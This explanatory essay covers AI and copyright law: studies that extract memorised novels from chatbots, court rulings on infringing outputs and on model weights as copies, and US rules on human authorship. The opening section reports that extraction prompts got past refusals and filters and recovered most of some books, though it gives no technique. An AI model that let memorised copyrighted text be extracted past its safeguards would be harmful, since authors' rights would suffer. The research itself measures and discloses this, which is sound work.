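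The companies do not normally give users the token probabilities, so the researchers measured length. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the book's own order, and divided the total by the length of the book. These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| System | Share of the book recovered | Longest near-verbatim passage |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 words |
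| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 words |

The researchers used different settings for each system, so the table does not rank them. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, but the rest may still be in its weights. The sample was also unrepresentative of literature, since Llama had heavily memorised most of the 13 books. Even so, most attempts on books still in copyright recovered 10 per cent or less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the exception, returning almost all of four books, two in copyright (the Harry Potter novel and *1984*) and two in the public domain.

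None of the systems could continue a novel published on 31 July 2025, after their training had ended. They also could not continue Courtney Milan's *The Duchess War*, which is in Books3. These percentages show that refusals and filters had not reliably kept memorised books from users, but they do not describe current systems, because developers have since replaced all four.

GPT-4.1's result for *A Game of Thrones* was harder to classify. The model produced no passage of the book long enough to count, so its score was zero. But its continuation used George R. R. Martin's characters and had a young knight face the same pale creatures in the same snowy wood. Copyright law may take this kind of resemblance into account, even though a test for matching words does not detect it.

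### Substantial similarity

Outputs rarely match an earlier work as exactly as the extracted Harry Potter text did, so courts need a way to judge partial resemblance. In the United States, a claimant must prove that they own the copyright, that the defendant copied the work, and that the two works are substantially similar in their protected expression. A telling similarity can help prove copying even if it is in material that copyright doesn't protect. Rural's fictitious subscribers showed that Feist had copied from its directory, but Feist still won because the listings it copied were not protected.

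A recent dispute between two novelists, which did not involve AI, depended on the same distinction. Lynne Freeman sued Tracy Wolff, who wrote the *Crave* series. *Freeman v. Deebs-Elkenaney* (2026), a note on the case by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, reports that both women had the same literary agent and that Freeman had sent the agent at least 10 to 15 drafts and copies of her notes. McMahon (2026), in *Decision and Order Granting Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, assumed that Wolff's side had access to the manuscript and that some resemblances pointed to copying, but still ruled for Wolff and the publishers because the decisive question was substantial similarity. Training on a novel puts a model in much the same position as a writer who had the drafts. It makes copying easier to believe, but an output infringes only if it takes enough of the novelist's expression.

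Whether an output is similar enough to infringe depends partly on the court. Judges in New York usually ask whether an ordinary observer would think that one work had taken its aesthetic appeal from the other, and they discount unprotected elements. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the West Coast, compares specific elements such as plot and dialogue, then asks whether an ordinary person would find the works similar in their "total concept and feel". Copyhype (2026), a copyright blog, reported in June that the full Ninth Circuit will reconsider this standard after five decades. Its decision will matter for generated works because generators imitate feel well, and a test that gives weight to feel comes closer to protecting style.

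### American rulings on outputs

Early claims over outputs failed for lack of similarity. In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, three visual artists argued that every picture from Stable Diffusion was an infringing derivative work because the model had trained on their pictures. They conceded in their complaint that no output was likely to closely match any particular training image. Philipp recounts in *Judge Throws Out Most of Artists' AI Copyright Infringement Claims* that the artists argued direct proof of copying made similarity unnecessary, but the judge was sceptical. The law firm Finnegan notes that an early ruling in *Kadrey* also stressed substantial similarity. The judge in *Andersen* later allowed an amended version of the artists' case to proceed.

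The authors suing OpenAI had more success when they pointed to particular outputs. In October 2025 Judge Sidney Stein in New York refused to dismiss their claim that ChatGPT's outputs infringe their copyrights. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that he relied on two outputs about Martin's books. According to Cullen and Dykman's *AI Lawsuits Are Coming*, Stein distinguished these outputs, which incorporated plot, characters, themes and tone, from news summaries, which repeat facts that nobody owns. He was deciding only whether the claim could go forward, and he expressed no view on fair use. Under his reasoning, an output could infringe without sharing a sentence with the novel.

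In July 2026 a federal judge in New York dismissed, for now, the freelance artist Robert Santora's claims that the publisher Hachette had used AI to make book covers that closely mimicked his. Santora had designed covers for the romance and thriller novelist Sandra Brown. According to Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now*, the judge found that he had not shown substantial similarity between his art and the new covers. The same test would apply to covers painted by a human designer. Farella Braun + Martel's *Romancing the AI* had pointed out at the start of the case that romance covers share many conventions, such as dramatic lighting and striking couples, which makes it hard to tell copying from common genre themes.

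A related dispute concerns the names and licence terms attached to open-source code. US law forbids removing such information to enable or conceal infringement. Programmers allege that GitHub did this when it trained Copilot, whose suggestions carry no licence notices. According to Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, the trial judge found no violation because Copilot's snippets were not identical to the programmers' code. The case is now before the Ninth Circuit. If the judge's reading stands, a few changes by the model would defeat this kind of claim, although the programmers could still sue for infringement if the code were similar enough to theirs.

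### Whether the weights are themselves a copy

If a model can reproduce a novel, the novel's text must be in its weights in some form. A German court has treated this as copying in itself. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. On 11 November 2025 the Munich Regional Court held that both the memorisation of the lyrics in the model and their appearance in ChatGPT's answers infringed copyright (AFP, *German music body wins copyright case against OpenAI*, 2025).

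The court's evidence resembled Cooper and colleagues' measurements on books. According to a passage quoted in Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT*, the tokens in the memorised lyrics often had probabilities close to 100 per cent. OpenAI relied on an exception that allows copying for text and data mining, the computer analysis of works to find patterns. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI*, explains that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data but not to training the model itself. In the court's view, retaining the lyrics in the model goes beyond analysing them. OpenAI's appeal is pending, according to *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a law firm's case summary.

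The same court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno over six well-known compositions, including "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young". Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that Suno undisputedly trained on the songs and that relatively simple prompts made it reproduce them. The judges compared the music themselves. According to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250,000 euro penalty*, they also applied American law to the training, which took place in the United States, and found that it was not fair use. They ordered Suno to stop storing the songs in its model as parameters (weights) or in any other form. Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026) notes that Suno can appeal.

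A week before the first Munich ruling, the High Court in London rejected Getty Images' claim that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. Getty had dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain, which left it relying on a rule against importing infringing copies. Sookman (2025) explains in *Copyright infringement and AI insights from Stability AI v Getty* that Getty argued the weights were an infringing copy because making them in Britain would have infringed. The judge held that an infringing copy must be a copy. In her view, training had altered the weights, but the weights did not store the photographs.

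The High Court's Getty decision is weak evidence about what model weights contain. Slaughter and May's *High Court grants Getty permission to appeal* notes that Getty never argued that the model was or included a copy of its works, so nobody at trial had reason to prove memorisation. GEMA did argue this, and won by showing that the model could reproduce the songs. The two courts may still disagree about the law, but they considered different facts. Tobitt (2025), in the trade publication Press Gazette, reported that the High Court gave Getty permission to appeal because the point had "potentially far-reaching ramifications". The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

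Getty had minor success with its trade mark claim because some of the model's pictures carried Getty's watermark. The watermarks were strong evidence that the model was trained on Getty's pictures, but not that any particular output copied a particular photograph.

When Cooper and colleagues wrote, no American court had accepted that a model is a derivative work. They argue that Llama 3.1 70B may be a derivative work of the few books it memorised almost completely. If a court agreed, US damages could reach $150,000 for each infringed work, and the court could order infringing copies destroyed. Cooper and colleagues also give the best answer to the Munich approach. If a model memorises a book but only ever returns text that does not infringe, the memorised copy is an internal step, and the developer has a strong fair use defence. That defence is harder to make for a company that publishes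 its weights, because it distributes the model itself.

### Which outputs are likely to be close

On this evidence, most outputs are probably far from any training work. This is true of the typical book in the studies, and probably of the picture of a weasel on the first day of high school, since the prompt doesn't refer to any particular existing drawing. The clearest exceptions are widely copied works, especially when a user names the work or supplies its first words. An output can also be close to a training work without matching it verbatim when the user asks for a known character or story.

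Extraction experiments cannot show how often ordinary users get close copies, because the researchers were trying to obtain them. People who want a free novel also have easier ways to find one. Cooper and colleagues suggest that someone who runs hundreds or thousands of prompts to force an infringing output should bear some of the responsibility. The case against the developer is stronger when a simple prompt is enough, as it was with Suno's model.

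An output can also be close to a work because the product has just looked the work up. Some products search for documents when a user asks a question and pass them to the model, a technique called retrieval. If the system then repeats an article it has fetched, the size of the training data is irrelevant. In July 2026 the Delhi High Court refused a preliminary order against OpenAI sought by the news agency ANI. ANI's examples of ChatGPT's answers dated from after the training, so they could not prove memorisation, and the court thought that both training and retrieval fell within an Indian copyright exception. In November an adviser to the European Union's top court was less favourable to a similar product, suggesting that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing responses, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Such opinions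 do not bind the court.

### Opacity and proof

A defendant gains little by pointing out that nobody can read a model's weights. American law does not excuse people who copy without knowing it. In 1976 a federal judge found that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" infringed "He's So Fine", while accepting that Harrison had copied it subconsciously. Nobody could inspect Harrison's memory, but the judge could compare the songs and knew that Harrison had heard the earlier one. The Munich court reasoned in much the same way about Suno.

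Secrecy about training data makes copying harder to prove, but less so for long passages of text. Cooper and colleagues found that the likeliest 50-token passage from a novel their model had not been trained on had about a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. A long match is therefore strong evidence that the model trained on that text, even if the developer refuses to say what was in its dataset. Such evidence can also be obtained cheaply. Ahmed and colleagues paid about $2.44 to recover three quarters of a Harry Potter book from Gemini 2.5 Pro. Copying is harder to prove for illustrators, because many pictures resemble one another by chance or convention.

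The developers' secrecy is often a bigger obstacle for claimants than the unreadable weights. Researchers could calculate probabilities for Llama because Meta publishes its weights. With a closed system, they see only the outputs the company allows, so a refusal may mean either that the model never memorised the work or that a filter is blocking it. Cooper and colleagues also consider class actions unsuitable for claims about memorisation, because it varies so much between books, even those by the same author.

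Judges can reduce secrecy by ordering disclosure. *LLM / Copyright*, an unsigned digest of such cases, reports that in January 2026 Stein upheld an order in the New York litigation requiring OpenAI to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised ChatGPT logs, and that a second order in March added 88 million more. Unlike the extraction experiments, these logs record what ordinary users asked for and received, so they could show how often outputs come close to the publishers' articles.

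## The American test: a person must determine the expression

In the United States, ownership of a model's output depends on who determined its expression, so proof that the model copied nothing would not establish who owns it. Every American court to consider whether an author must be human has held that one must. The U.S. Copyright Office adds that someone who uses a generator owns only the expression she determined herself. People still disagree about how much a user has to decide.

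The Office's view matters because American authors generally have to register a work before they can sue for infringement, even though copyright exists as soon as a person fixes an original work. A certificate also leads courts to presume that the copyright is valid. Judges can overrule the Office if they decide it was wrong.

### Authors before generative AI

In 1884 the U.S. Supreme Court held that a photograph could have an author. A lithographic company had copied Napoleon Sarony's portrait of Oscar Wilde and argued that a camera merely records what is in front of it. The Court found that the picture owed its origin to Sarony because he had posed Wilde, chosen the costume and draperies, arranged the light and shade, and drawn out the expression he wanted.

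The same reasoning limits a photographer's copyright. Neil Gorsuch, then an appeals judge, explained in 2008 that copyright covers a photograph to the extent that it reflects the photographer's own decisions about pose, lighting and the like. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) relies on both cases to defend the Office's refusal to register a picture Jason Allen made with Midjourney.

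Two American appeals courts have considered whether a person who instructs others can be an author. In 1989 the Ninth Circuit held that a woman who told programmers what her company's software should do, and how it should sort data, was not an author of the code, because the programmers wrote it. Two years later the Third Circuit held that a man who had a printing firm assemble a composite map could be its author, because he had directed the work in specific detail and the printer only had to transcribe what he had decided. An author can therefore leave the physical work to others but must make the decisions about expression.

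In 2011 the Seventh Circuit refused copyright in a Chicago wildflower garden because nature determined the plants' form. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit held that a macaque could not sue over photographs it had taken of itself. In 1997, however, the Ninth Circuit had upheld copyright in a book that believers attributed to celestial beings, because people had formulated the questions put to these beings and had selected and arranged the answers. The Copyright Office now takes a similar approach to machine-generated sentences and pictures, and will register a person's creative arrangement of them.

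### Thaler v. Perlmutter

Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, built a system he calls the Creativity Machine. In 2019 he applied to register a picture it had generated, "A Recent Entrance to Paradise". He named the machine as sole author and himself as owner, and wrote that the picture was "created autonomously by machine". The Copyright Office refused. Thaler twice asked it to reconsider, and both times he agreed that the picture lacked traditional human authorship. He was challenging the human authorship requirement itself, so he did not claim any human contribution for the Office to assess.

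CALI's *Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter of a law casebook, reprints the 2023 opinion in which Judge Beryl Howell upheld the refusal. She called human authorship "a bedrock requirement of copyright" and reasoned that copyright exists to encourage people to create, while machines need no encouragement. She also wrote that courts would have to decide how much human input makes a user an author, because of the "increased attenuation of human creativity from the actual generation of the final work". Thaler's case did not raise this harder question.

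Thaler appealed to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and lost in March 2025. Congress did not define "author" in the Copyright Act of 1976. In the D.C. Circuit's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), Judge Patricia Millett therefore looked at what Congress took for granted about authors elsewhere in the Act:

- An author owns the copyright as soon as the work exists, so an author must be able to own property.
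- Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years.
- When an author dies, certain rights pass to a widow or widower, children or grandchildren.
- The owner has to sign any transfer of the copyright.
- An unpublished work qualifies whatever its author's nationality or domicile.
- Joint authors must intend to merge their contributions into one work.
- Where Congress mentioned machines, it treated them as tools that people own, use and repair.

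Millett did not make any one of these a condition of authorship. Many authors have no children, and in the nineteenth century married women wrote books whose copyrights they could not legally own. She argued that the Act as a whole makes sense only if authors are human. This is good evidence of what Congress assumed in 1976, but weaker evidence that Congress considered machine authors and rejected them, so the court's account of the history also matters.

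In 1966 the head of the Copyright Office reported to Congress that computers were raising difficult questions of authorship. He thought the crucial question was whether the computer was merely an assisting instrument or had itself conceived and executed the traditional elements of authorship. The Office adopted an explicit rule requiring human authorship in 1973. The following year Congress set up an expert commission, CONTU, to study copyright and new technology. CONTU concluded in 1978 that there was no reasonable basis for thinking that a computer contributes authorship to anything.

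CONTU's reasoning does not fit today's generators well, because CONTU compared a computer to a camera or typewriter, which does only what a person directs. If that were true of Midjourney, users would determine every detail of their pictures and own them entirely. The Office denies them ownership because Midjourney fills in details they never specified. CONTU's report therefore supports the government when a machine is named as author, but not when a person claims authorship. The 1966 question is more useful in the second case, since it allowed for a computer that does more than assist.

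Thaler relied on a dictionary that defines an author as "one that originates or creates something". He also pointed out that a company can be an author, because American law treats an employer as the author of what its staff create at work. Millett replied that Congress had deliberately said only that an employer is "considered the author", which transfers to the employer the rights in something that a person created. For the same reason, Thaler could not claim the picture as the machine's employer.

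Thaler argued that the rule would discourage creative work with AI. Millett answered that people can still own what they create with AI's help, and that the Creativity Machine does not respond to economic incentives. If anyone builds a machine that does, like the android Data in *Star Trek*, she would leave the problem to Congress and the Copyright Office.

Thaler first claimed in the district court that he had instructed and directed the machine. Judge Howell refused to consider this because it contradicted what he had told the Copyright Office. He challenged her decision on appeal in a single sentence, which the D.C. Circuit held was not enough to preserve the argument. As a result, neither court decided whether someone who builds a generator and runs it is the author of its output.

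Millett said that the human authorship requirement allows copyright in work made with AI, as long as the author is "the person who created, operated, or used artificial intelligence". She treated disagreements about how much that person must contribute as irrelevant to Thaler's case. Wolters Kluwer's *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a commentary on the ruling, welcomes the result but predicts that the requirement will have little practical effect.

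### What the Supreme Court's refusal settles

Thaler's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked the Supreme Court whether AI output can have copyright "without a direct, traditional authorial contribution by a natural person". The government opposed the petition on 23 January 2026, according to Reed Smith's *DOJ Files SCOTUS Brief Opposing Thaler’s Bid* (2026). Patently-O's *Government Urges Supreme Court to Deny AI Copyright Case* (2026) observed that the government relied only on the statute, without arguing about innovation or the economy, and that its description of the human authorship requirement seemed more permissive than the Copyright Office's own.

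On 2 March 2026 the Court declined, without comment, to hear the case (Bomboy, 2026, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*). Both sides of the debate had wanted it to clarify the law, according to IPWatchdog's *Supreme Court Denies Thaler’s Latest Attempt to Register Copyright to AI-Generated Image* (2026). Phyllis Schlafly Eagles (2025) was among the groups that had asked the Court to hear the case, and wanted it to rule on whether the Constitution itself requires a human author.

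When the Supreme Court declines a case, it does not endorse the lower court's decision. The law firm Mayer Brown notes in *Supreme Court Denies Review in AI Authorship Case* (2026) that the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, but the justices have not addressed the question. Thaler's attempt to register the picture with a machine as its author is over. The ruling binds the federal trial court in Washington, where applicants can sue the Office if it refuses them. Judges elsewhere may disagree, although none has so far.

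The D.C. Circuit decided the case on the statute alone, so whether the Constitution's copyright clause covers only human authors remains open. If it does, Congress could not use that clause to give copyright to machine-made works. Otherwise, Congress could do so by amending the Act. The refusal also did not settle how much a person must contribute to an AI-assisted work, which is the issue in most real applications.

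### The Copyright Office's four questions

When the U.S. Copyright Office announced its January 2025 report, it said that copyright can protect generated output only where "a human author has determined sufficient expressive elements". The Office had received more than 10,000 comments before the report, about half of them on whether AI output can have copyright. The vast majority of commenters on that question agreed that existing law was adequate and that copyright should not cover material made wholly by AI, but they disagreed about output to which a person had contributed.

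An examiner doesn't have to accept or reject a work as a whole, because one part may have a human author and another may not. The report's categories amount to four questions about each part:

1. Did the AI only assist a person who made the expression herself? If so, its use does not affect her copyright.
2. Did the person only write prompts? If so, she has no copyright in the output, however detailed the prompts were.
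3. Did the person give the model a work of her own, and can people still perceive it in the output? If so, her copyright covers what they can perceive.
4. Did the person select, arrange or modify the output creatively? If so, her copyright covers that contribution.

Skadden's *Copyright Office Publishes Report on Copyrightability of AI-Generated Materials* (2025) gives two examples of AI assisting a person: removing an unwanted element from an image, and suggesting ideas that the person then develops into her own expression. A novelist who asks a chatbot for ten possible endings and writes one of them herself owns the copyright in that ending.

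The Office bases its rule on prompts on the view that they "essentially function as instructions that convey unprotectible ideas", in a passage quoted in Barry Sookman's *Understanding the copyrightability of AI* (2025). As an example, the Office prompted a generator for a bespectacled cat in a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe. Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2* recounts that the picture included these things, but that the system also determined the cat's breed, colouring, pose and expression, and added a human hand that the prompt had not requested. The Office compared repeated prompting to re-rolling dice, because the user gets more results to choose from but no more control over any of them.

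The Office limited this conclusion to the technology generally available in January 2025, and said it might decide differently if prompts came to control expression closely. A year later, the government acknowledged in its Colorado brief that models released since early 2025 let users edit a picture step by step in plain English, but said that Allen's case did not concern those models. The rule on prompts is therefore the part of the test that better tools are most likely to change.

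The Office's example for the third question is *Rose Enigma*, a picture by the artist Kris Kashtanova, who drew a masked face with roses by hand and gave the drawing to a generator along with written prompts. The output kept the outline of the mask, the position of the nose, mouth and cheekbones, and the arrangement of the stems, rosebuds and leaves. The Office registered the picture after Kashtanova excluded from the claim what the software had added, such as the realistic, three-dimensional look of the lips and rosebuds and the lighting in the background.

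Under this test, a person who only types the prompt "a weasel on the first day of high school" has no copyright in the resulting picture. If she first draws a weasel slouching against a locker, and the pose and the lines of the locker are still visible in the output, she has copyright in those elements. If she puts twelve generated weasels into a comic strip and writes the dialogue, she has copyright in the dialogue and, if it is creative enough, the arrangement. In both cases, she has no copyright in details the system added, such as a blue rucksack.

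### Disclaimers

A disclaimer is a statement in a copyright registration that excludes parts of the work from the applicant's claim. The Office requires one for AI-generated material if the work contains more than a trivial amount of it. A few words are enough, such as "background artwork generated by artificial intelligence". The Office does not ask for a list of the tools or an estimate of how much each contributed.

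The requirement is older than AI. In 1909 the application form had a space for the new material in a revised book. A publisher who adds an introduction and illustrations to a public domain novel has to exclude the novel from the claim, and a musician who samples someone else's recording has to exclude the sample. Congress authorised the Office to ask for any information that bears on the existence, ownership or duration of a copyright.

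Disclaimers matter because courts rely on the registration certificate. If an applicant disclaimed nothing, a judge would start by presuming that the applicant created everything in the file, and a rival accused of copying would have to prove otherwise. The Fashion Law's *Copyright Office Doubles Down on AI Authorship Stance in the Midjourney Case* calls the disclaimer requirement highly consequential but little discussed. The requirement decided Allen's case. The Office offered to register his own changes to the picture if he disclaimed the underlying Midjourney image, but he insisted on claiming the whole.

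### Zarya of the Dawn

Another of Kashtanova's works tested how the Office treats pictures made from prompts alone. *Zarya of the Dawn* is an 18-page comic book with text by Kashtanova and images from Midjourney. The Office registered the book without knowing about Midjourney, because the application had not mentioned it. According to JD Supra, a website that publishes lawyers' commentary, the Office found out from Kashtanova's public statements. It then asked for an explanation.

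Kashtanova replied that the images had taken hundreds or thousands of prompts, and that more than a year could pass before an image matched the original idea. In February 2023 the Office cancelled the registration and issued a narrower one, which covers the text and the selection, coordination and arrangement of the words and pictures, but not the pictures themselves. *Copyright Office*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, reproduces much of the Office's letter.

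The Office found that the user did not own the output, since there was a "significant distance" between a user's instructions to Midjourney and the picture that comes back. Defenders of generated works often cite a different distance, the one between an output and the training data, as proof that the output is new.

In its letter, the Office compared the prompts with instructions to a commissioned artist. One prompt asked for a holographic elderly woman named Raya, with curly hair, inside a spaceship. An illustrator given that description would have been the author of the resulting image, and typing it into an image search engine would not have made Kashtanova the author of the results. The Office accepted, however, that Kashtanova's later edits to individual images could qualify for copyright if they were creative enough.

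### SURYAST

The US Copyright Office refused to register *SURYAST*, a picture that the AI painting program RAGHAV generated for Ankit Sahni, although he had contributed more than a prompt. Sahni gave RAGHAV a photograph he had taken of a building at sunset, an image of Vincent van Gogh's *The Starry Night*, and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. His 2021 application named both himself and RAGHAV as authors.

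The U.S. Copyright Office's Review Board refused to register any part of SURYAST in its *Second Request for Reconsideration for Refusal to Register SURYAST* (2023). The Board found that the program RAGHAV had determined how to combine the two images, including where the sunset, clouds and building would appear and in what colours. It considered Sahni's choice of a single number for the strength of the style too trivial to count. Sahni also weakened his case by first calling the program's contribution "distinct, disparate and independent" from his, and only later describing it as an assistive tool like a camera.

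The Board considered Sahni's photograph an earlier work on which *SURYAST* was based, so only the new material counted, which the software had produced. Sahni could still apply to register the photograph separately.

This is hard to reconcile with *Rose Enigma*. Kashtanova's drawing was also an earlier work, yet the Office registered the parts of it that were visible in the output. Sahni claimed that the output kept the contours of the building in his photograph and its composition, with the sky filling the upper two thirds. If he applied again and claimed only those features, he would have a much better argument under the January 2025 report.

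### A Single Piece of American Cheese

Kent Keirsey, who runs the image-generation software company Invoke, set out to show that artists could register works made with its software. He generated an image of a face in coloured stained glass, with a third eye on its forehead. He then edited it by inpainting, in which the user marks an area of a picture, the model generates several replacements for that area alone, and the user picks one. PetaPixel's *This is the First-Ever AI Image to Be Granted Copyright Protection* (2025) reports roughly 35 such edits.

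The Office refused the application in August 2024 but registered the picture on 30 January 2025, the day after it released its report. Invoke says it claimed only the selection, coordination and arrangement of the inpainted pieces, not any individual piece. *AI-generated image received copyright registration based on “selection, coordination, and arrangement”* (2025), a post on the AI and copyright blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, adds that Invoke is legally the author because Keirsey made the picture as its employee. Thaler cited this kind of company authorship, but here a person had made the creative choices.

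In *Cheese and AI* (Patry Copyright Blog, 2025), the copyright scholar William Patry sets the first image beside the final one and comments, "Not much difference, one might say." The changes had taken about 10 minutes, but the time should not matter, since American law does not reward effort and a photographer can make an original picture in a fraction of a second. The small visible difference matters more because it affects how much the registration protects.

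Keirsey's copyright is probably thin, like that in a creative selection of facts. Another artist could copy one glass fragment, or ask a generator for a stained-glass face with three eyes, without infringing. She would infringe if she copied the arrangement that Keirsey built through his choices. To prove that, Invoke would have to show which features came from his arrangement and which were already in the first generated image.

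The Office will not treat a user as an author for choosing one complete image out of hundreds, but it will register a picture that combines 35 choices. This distinction follows existing law, which has long protected creative arrangements of unprotected material. It also lets applicants turn a picture they don't own into one they partly own by replacing pieces of it and recording their choices. *U.S. Copyright Office Grants Registration to AI-Generated Artwork* (2025), a commentary from Harvard Law School, also treats the decision as showing how the Office will apply its standard for compilations.

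### How many works the Office has registered

In December 2023 the Office said it had granted about 100 registrations that year for works containing AI-generated material. By January 2025 it had registered hundreds in total. A year later, the government put the figure at thousands in its Colorado brief, but that count was of works "created using AI", which may be a broader category.

The Office examines about half a million applications a year, so even 5,000 registrations would equal 1 per cent of one year's applications. The totals also do not show how much of each work copyright covers. A long novel with a generated picture on one page and *A Single Piece of American Cheese* each count as one registration. The totals omit works whose applicants did not mention AI.

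### Objections to the test

Many lawyers complain that the line is unclear. Mondaq's *Copyright Office Solidifies Stance on the Copyrightability of AI-Generated Works* notes that the Office treats control as the determining factor and supports this with joint-authorship cases. But control is a matter of degree, and assistive tools also fill in details. Software that removes a passer-by from a photograph has to invent the wall behind him. The Office would call that assistance, but it would not treat a user as the author of a wall generated from a prompt. The Motion Picture Association warned in 2023 that the Office's definition of generative AI was broad enough to cover tools film studios already used. A lawyer quoted by the firm McKool Smith predicts a "cloud of uncertainty" over AI-assisted works that only litigation can clear up.

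The Office replies that authorship has always depended on the facts of each case, and that existing law can handle these questions without new legislation. In the example of the photograph, the photographer controlled almost everything except a patch of wall, which may be too small to need a disclaimer. This case-by-case approach works for clear cases, but it offers less guidance to an illustrator who has repainted a third of a generated scene and wants to know, before signing a contract, what she can sell.

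Another objection is that the test rewards concealment. Thaler lost because he disclosed the machine's role, and had he named himself as the author instead, the Office might well have registered the picture. Kashtanova had a full registration until the Office learned about the Midjourney images. Allen's application did not mention AI either, but press coverage alerted the Office.

The Office answers that disclosure burdens honest applicants little, because a brief statement is enough and they keep the rights in whatever they created. If an applicant conceals machine-generated material, the Office can cancel the registration, and a court can disregard it if the applicant knowingly gave false information that would have led to a refusal. In 2023 a federal court in New Mexico invalidated a registration because the claimant had knowingly failed to exclude material that someone else had created.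 Knowingly making a false statement about a material fact is also a crime, with a fine of up to $2,500.

These penalties give applicants a reason to be honest, but the Office understates how much applicants can lose by disclosing. If nearly all of a picture's commercial value lies in the generated image, a registration that covers only a few retouched details is worth little. An applicant who expects never to be sued or questioned may prefer to stay silent.

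Critics also doubt that the Office can enforce the rule. It receives half a million applications a year, about 2,000 every working day, and a finished picture often gives no sign of how it was made. In practice the Office asks questions when an application mentions AI, as Sahni's did, or when it hears about a work from another source.

The Office does not claim to investigate every work. It relies on what applicants submit and on its correspondence with them, and it has never checked whether each novelist wrote her own novel. The certificate creates only a presumption, which a defendant can challenge in court by demanding drafts, working files and records of prompts. This is a reasonable answer for works that people litigate, because the parties have a motive to find out how the work was made. But if nobody challenges a registration, a licensee who pays for a picture because of its certificate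 may never learn that a machine determined most of it.

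## Whether prompting and choosing make the user an author

No American court has decided whether someone who directs an image generator is the author of what it returns. Stephen Thaler's lawsuit could not settle the question because he had told the Copyright Office that his picture had no human author. Jason Allen, a Colorado artist, instead named himself as sole author of a picture that he had generated with Midjourney and then edited. In September 2024 he sued the Office for refusing to register the picture as a whole. In his view, a person who keeps instructing a machine until it returns the picture he has in mind is doing what authors have always done.

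### How Allen made the picture

*Théâtre D'opéra Spatial* shows robed figures in a vast, ornate hall, facing a bright, round opening. In August 2022 it won first prize, worth $300, in a digital art category for emerging artists at the Colorado State Fair. The two judges later said they had not known that Midjourney used AI, but would have chosen the picture anyway.

According to the brief the U.S. Copyright Office filed with the Colorado court in January 2026, Allen entered text prompts at least 624 times, and Midjourney returned four pictures each time. He also used Midjourney's variations feature, which returns four more pictures similar in style and composition to a chosen one. Once he found a picture acceptable, he enlarged it in Midjourney, corrected flaws and cosmetic details in Photoshop, and enlarged it again with Gigapixel AI.

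Allen never gave the Office his prompts. He told the examiner that they covered the subject, type of scene, tone, use of colour, composition and era, among other things. He compared revealing them to explaining a magic trick, which seems less impressive once people know how it works. This secrecy has probably hurt his case, because neither the Office nor the judge can compare what he asked for with what he got.

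### The camera comparison

In August 2025 Allen asked the court for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. *Filling the Gap Left by Thaler*, by the law firm Munck Wilson, quotes his claim to "a very high degree of direct creative involvement" in generating the picture. His main comparison is with photography. Law360's page on the case, *Allen v. Perlmutter*, summarises his argument that he should have a copyright just as people who use cameras and cellphones do.

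Mondaq's *When 600 Prompts Still Aren't Enough* explains that Allen's argument relies on *Burrow-Giles v. Sarony* (1884), the Supreme Court's decision about the portrait of Oscar Wilde. The Court held that a photograph can be an author's work if it represents his own original conception. Allen reads this to mean that a machine may form the image as long as the conception is human.

Allen's lawyers also cited a law review article by Christine Haight Farley, who claims that Sarony relied on assistants to stage the scene and operate the camera. If so, Sarony directed other people and approved the result, which looks more like what Allen did than what most people think a photographer does. The government replied that the Court never considered any assistants. That is a fair reading of the precedent, since the Court credited Sarony with posing Wilde and arranging the light, and its reasoning depends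 on those decisions. But if Farley is right, it is harder to insist that an author must form the image by hand. The government agrees that someone can be an author without physically making the work.

Allen also argues that the picture easily meets the low standard of originality. IPWatchdog's *AI Artist Challenges Copyright Office Denial of AI-Assisted Work* (2025) quotes his motion, in which he says that the Office never accused him of copying and that a picture that won a state art competition can hardly be "garden variety". The government answered that it had never called the picture uncreative but had asked who supplied the creativity, which the prize does not show.

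Edward Lee, a law professor, filed a brief supporting Allen in September 2025, according to the Artificial Inventor Project. Allen's case shares a lawyer with Thaler's. IPWatchdog's *Professors Press SCOTUS to Affirm Copyright Protection for AI-Created Works* (2025) reports that a group of professors supporting Thaler told the Supreme Court that the Office's test was unworkable and discouraged innovation. They cited the refusal to accept Allen's 600 prompts and said that no U.S. case had granted copyright in an AI-generated work, even where the human contribution was substantial. The professors were right if they meant court rulings, but the Office had registered Kent Keirsey's stained-glass face in January 2025.

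### Why the government calls prompts ideas

The government relies on a 1989 Supreme Court case about a sculpture, which said that, as a general rule, the author is the person who translates an idea into a fixed, tangible expression. The government argues that Allen supplied ideas and Midjourney translated them. It compares him to an art collector who commissions a painting, gives the artist general directions and rejects several attempts before accepting one, none of which makes the collector the painting's author.

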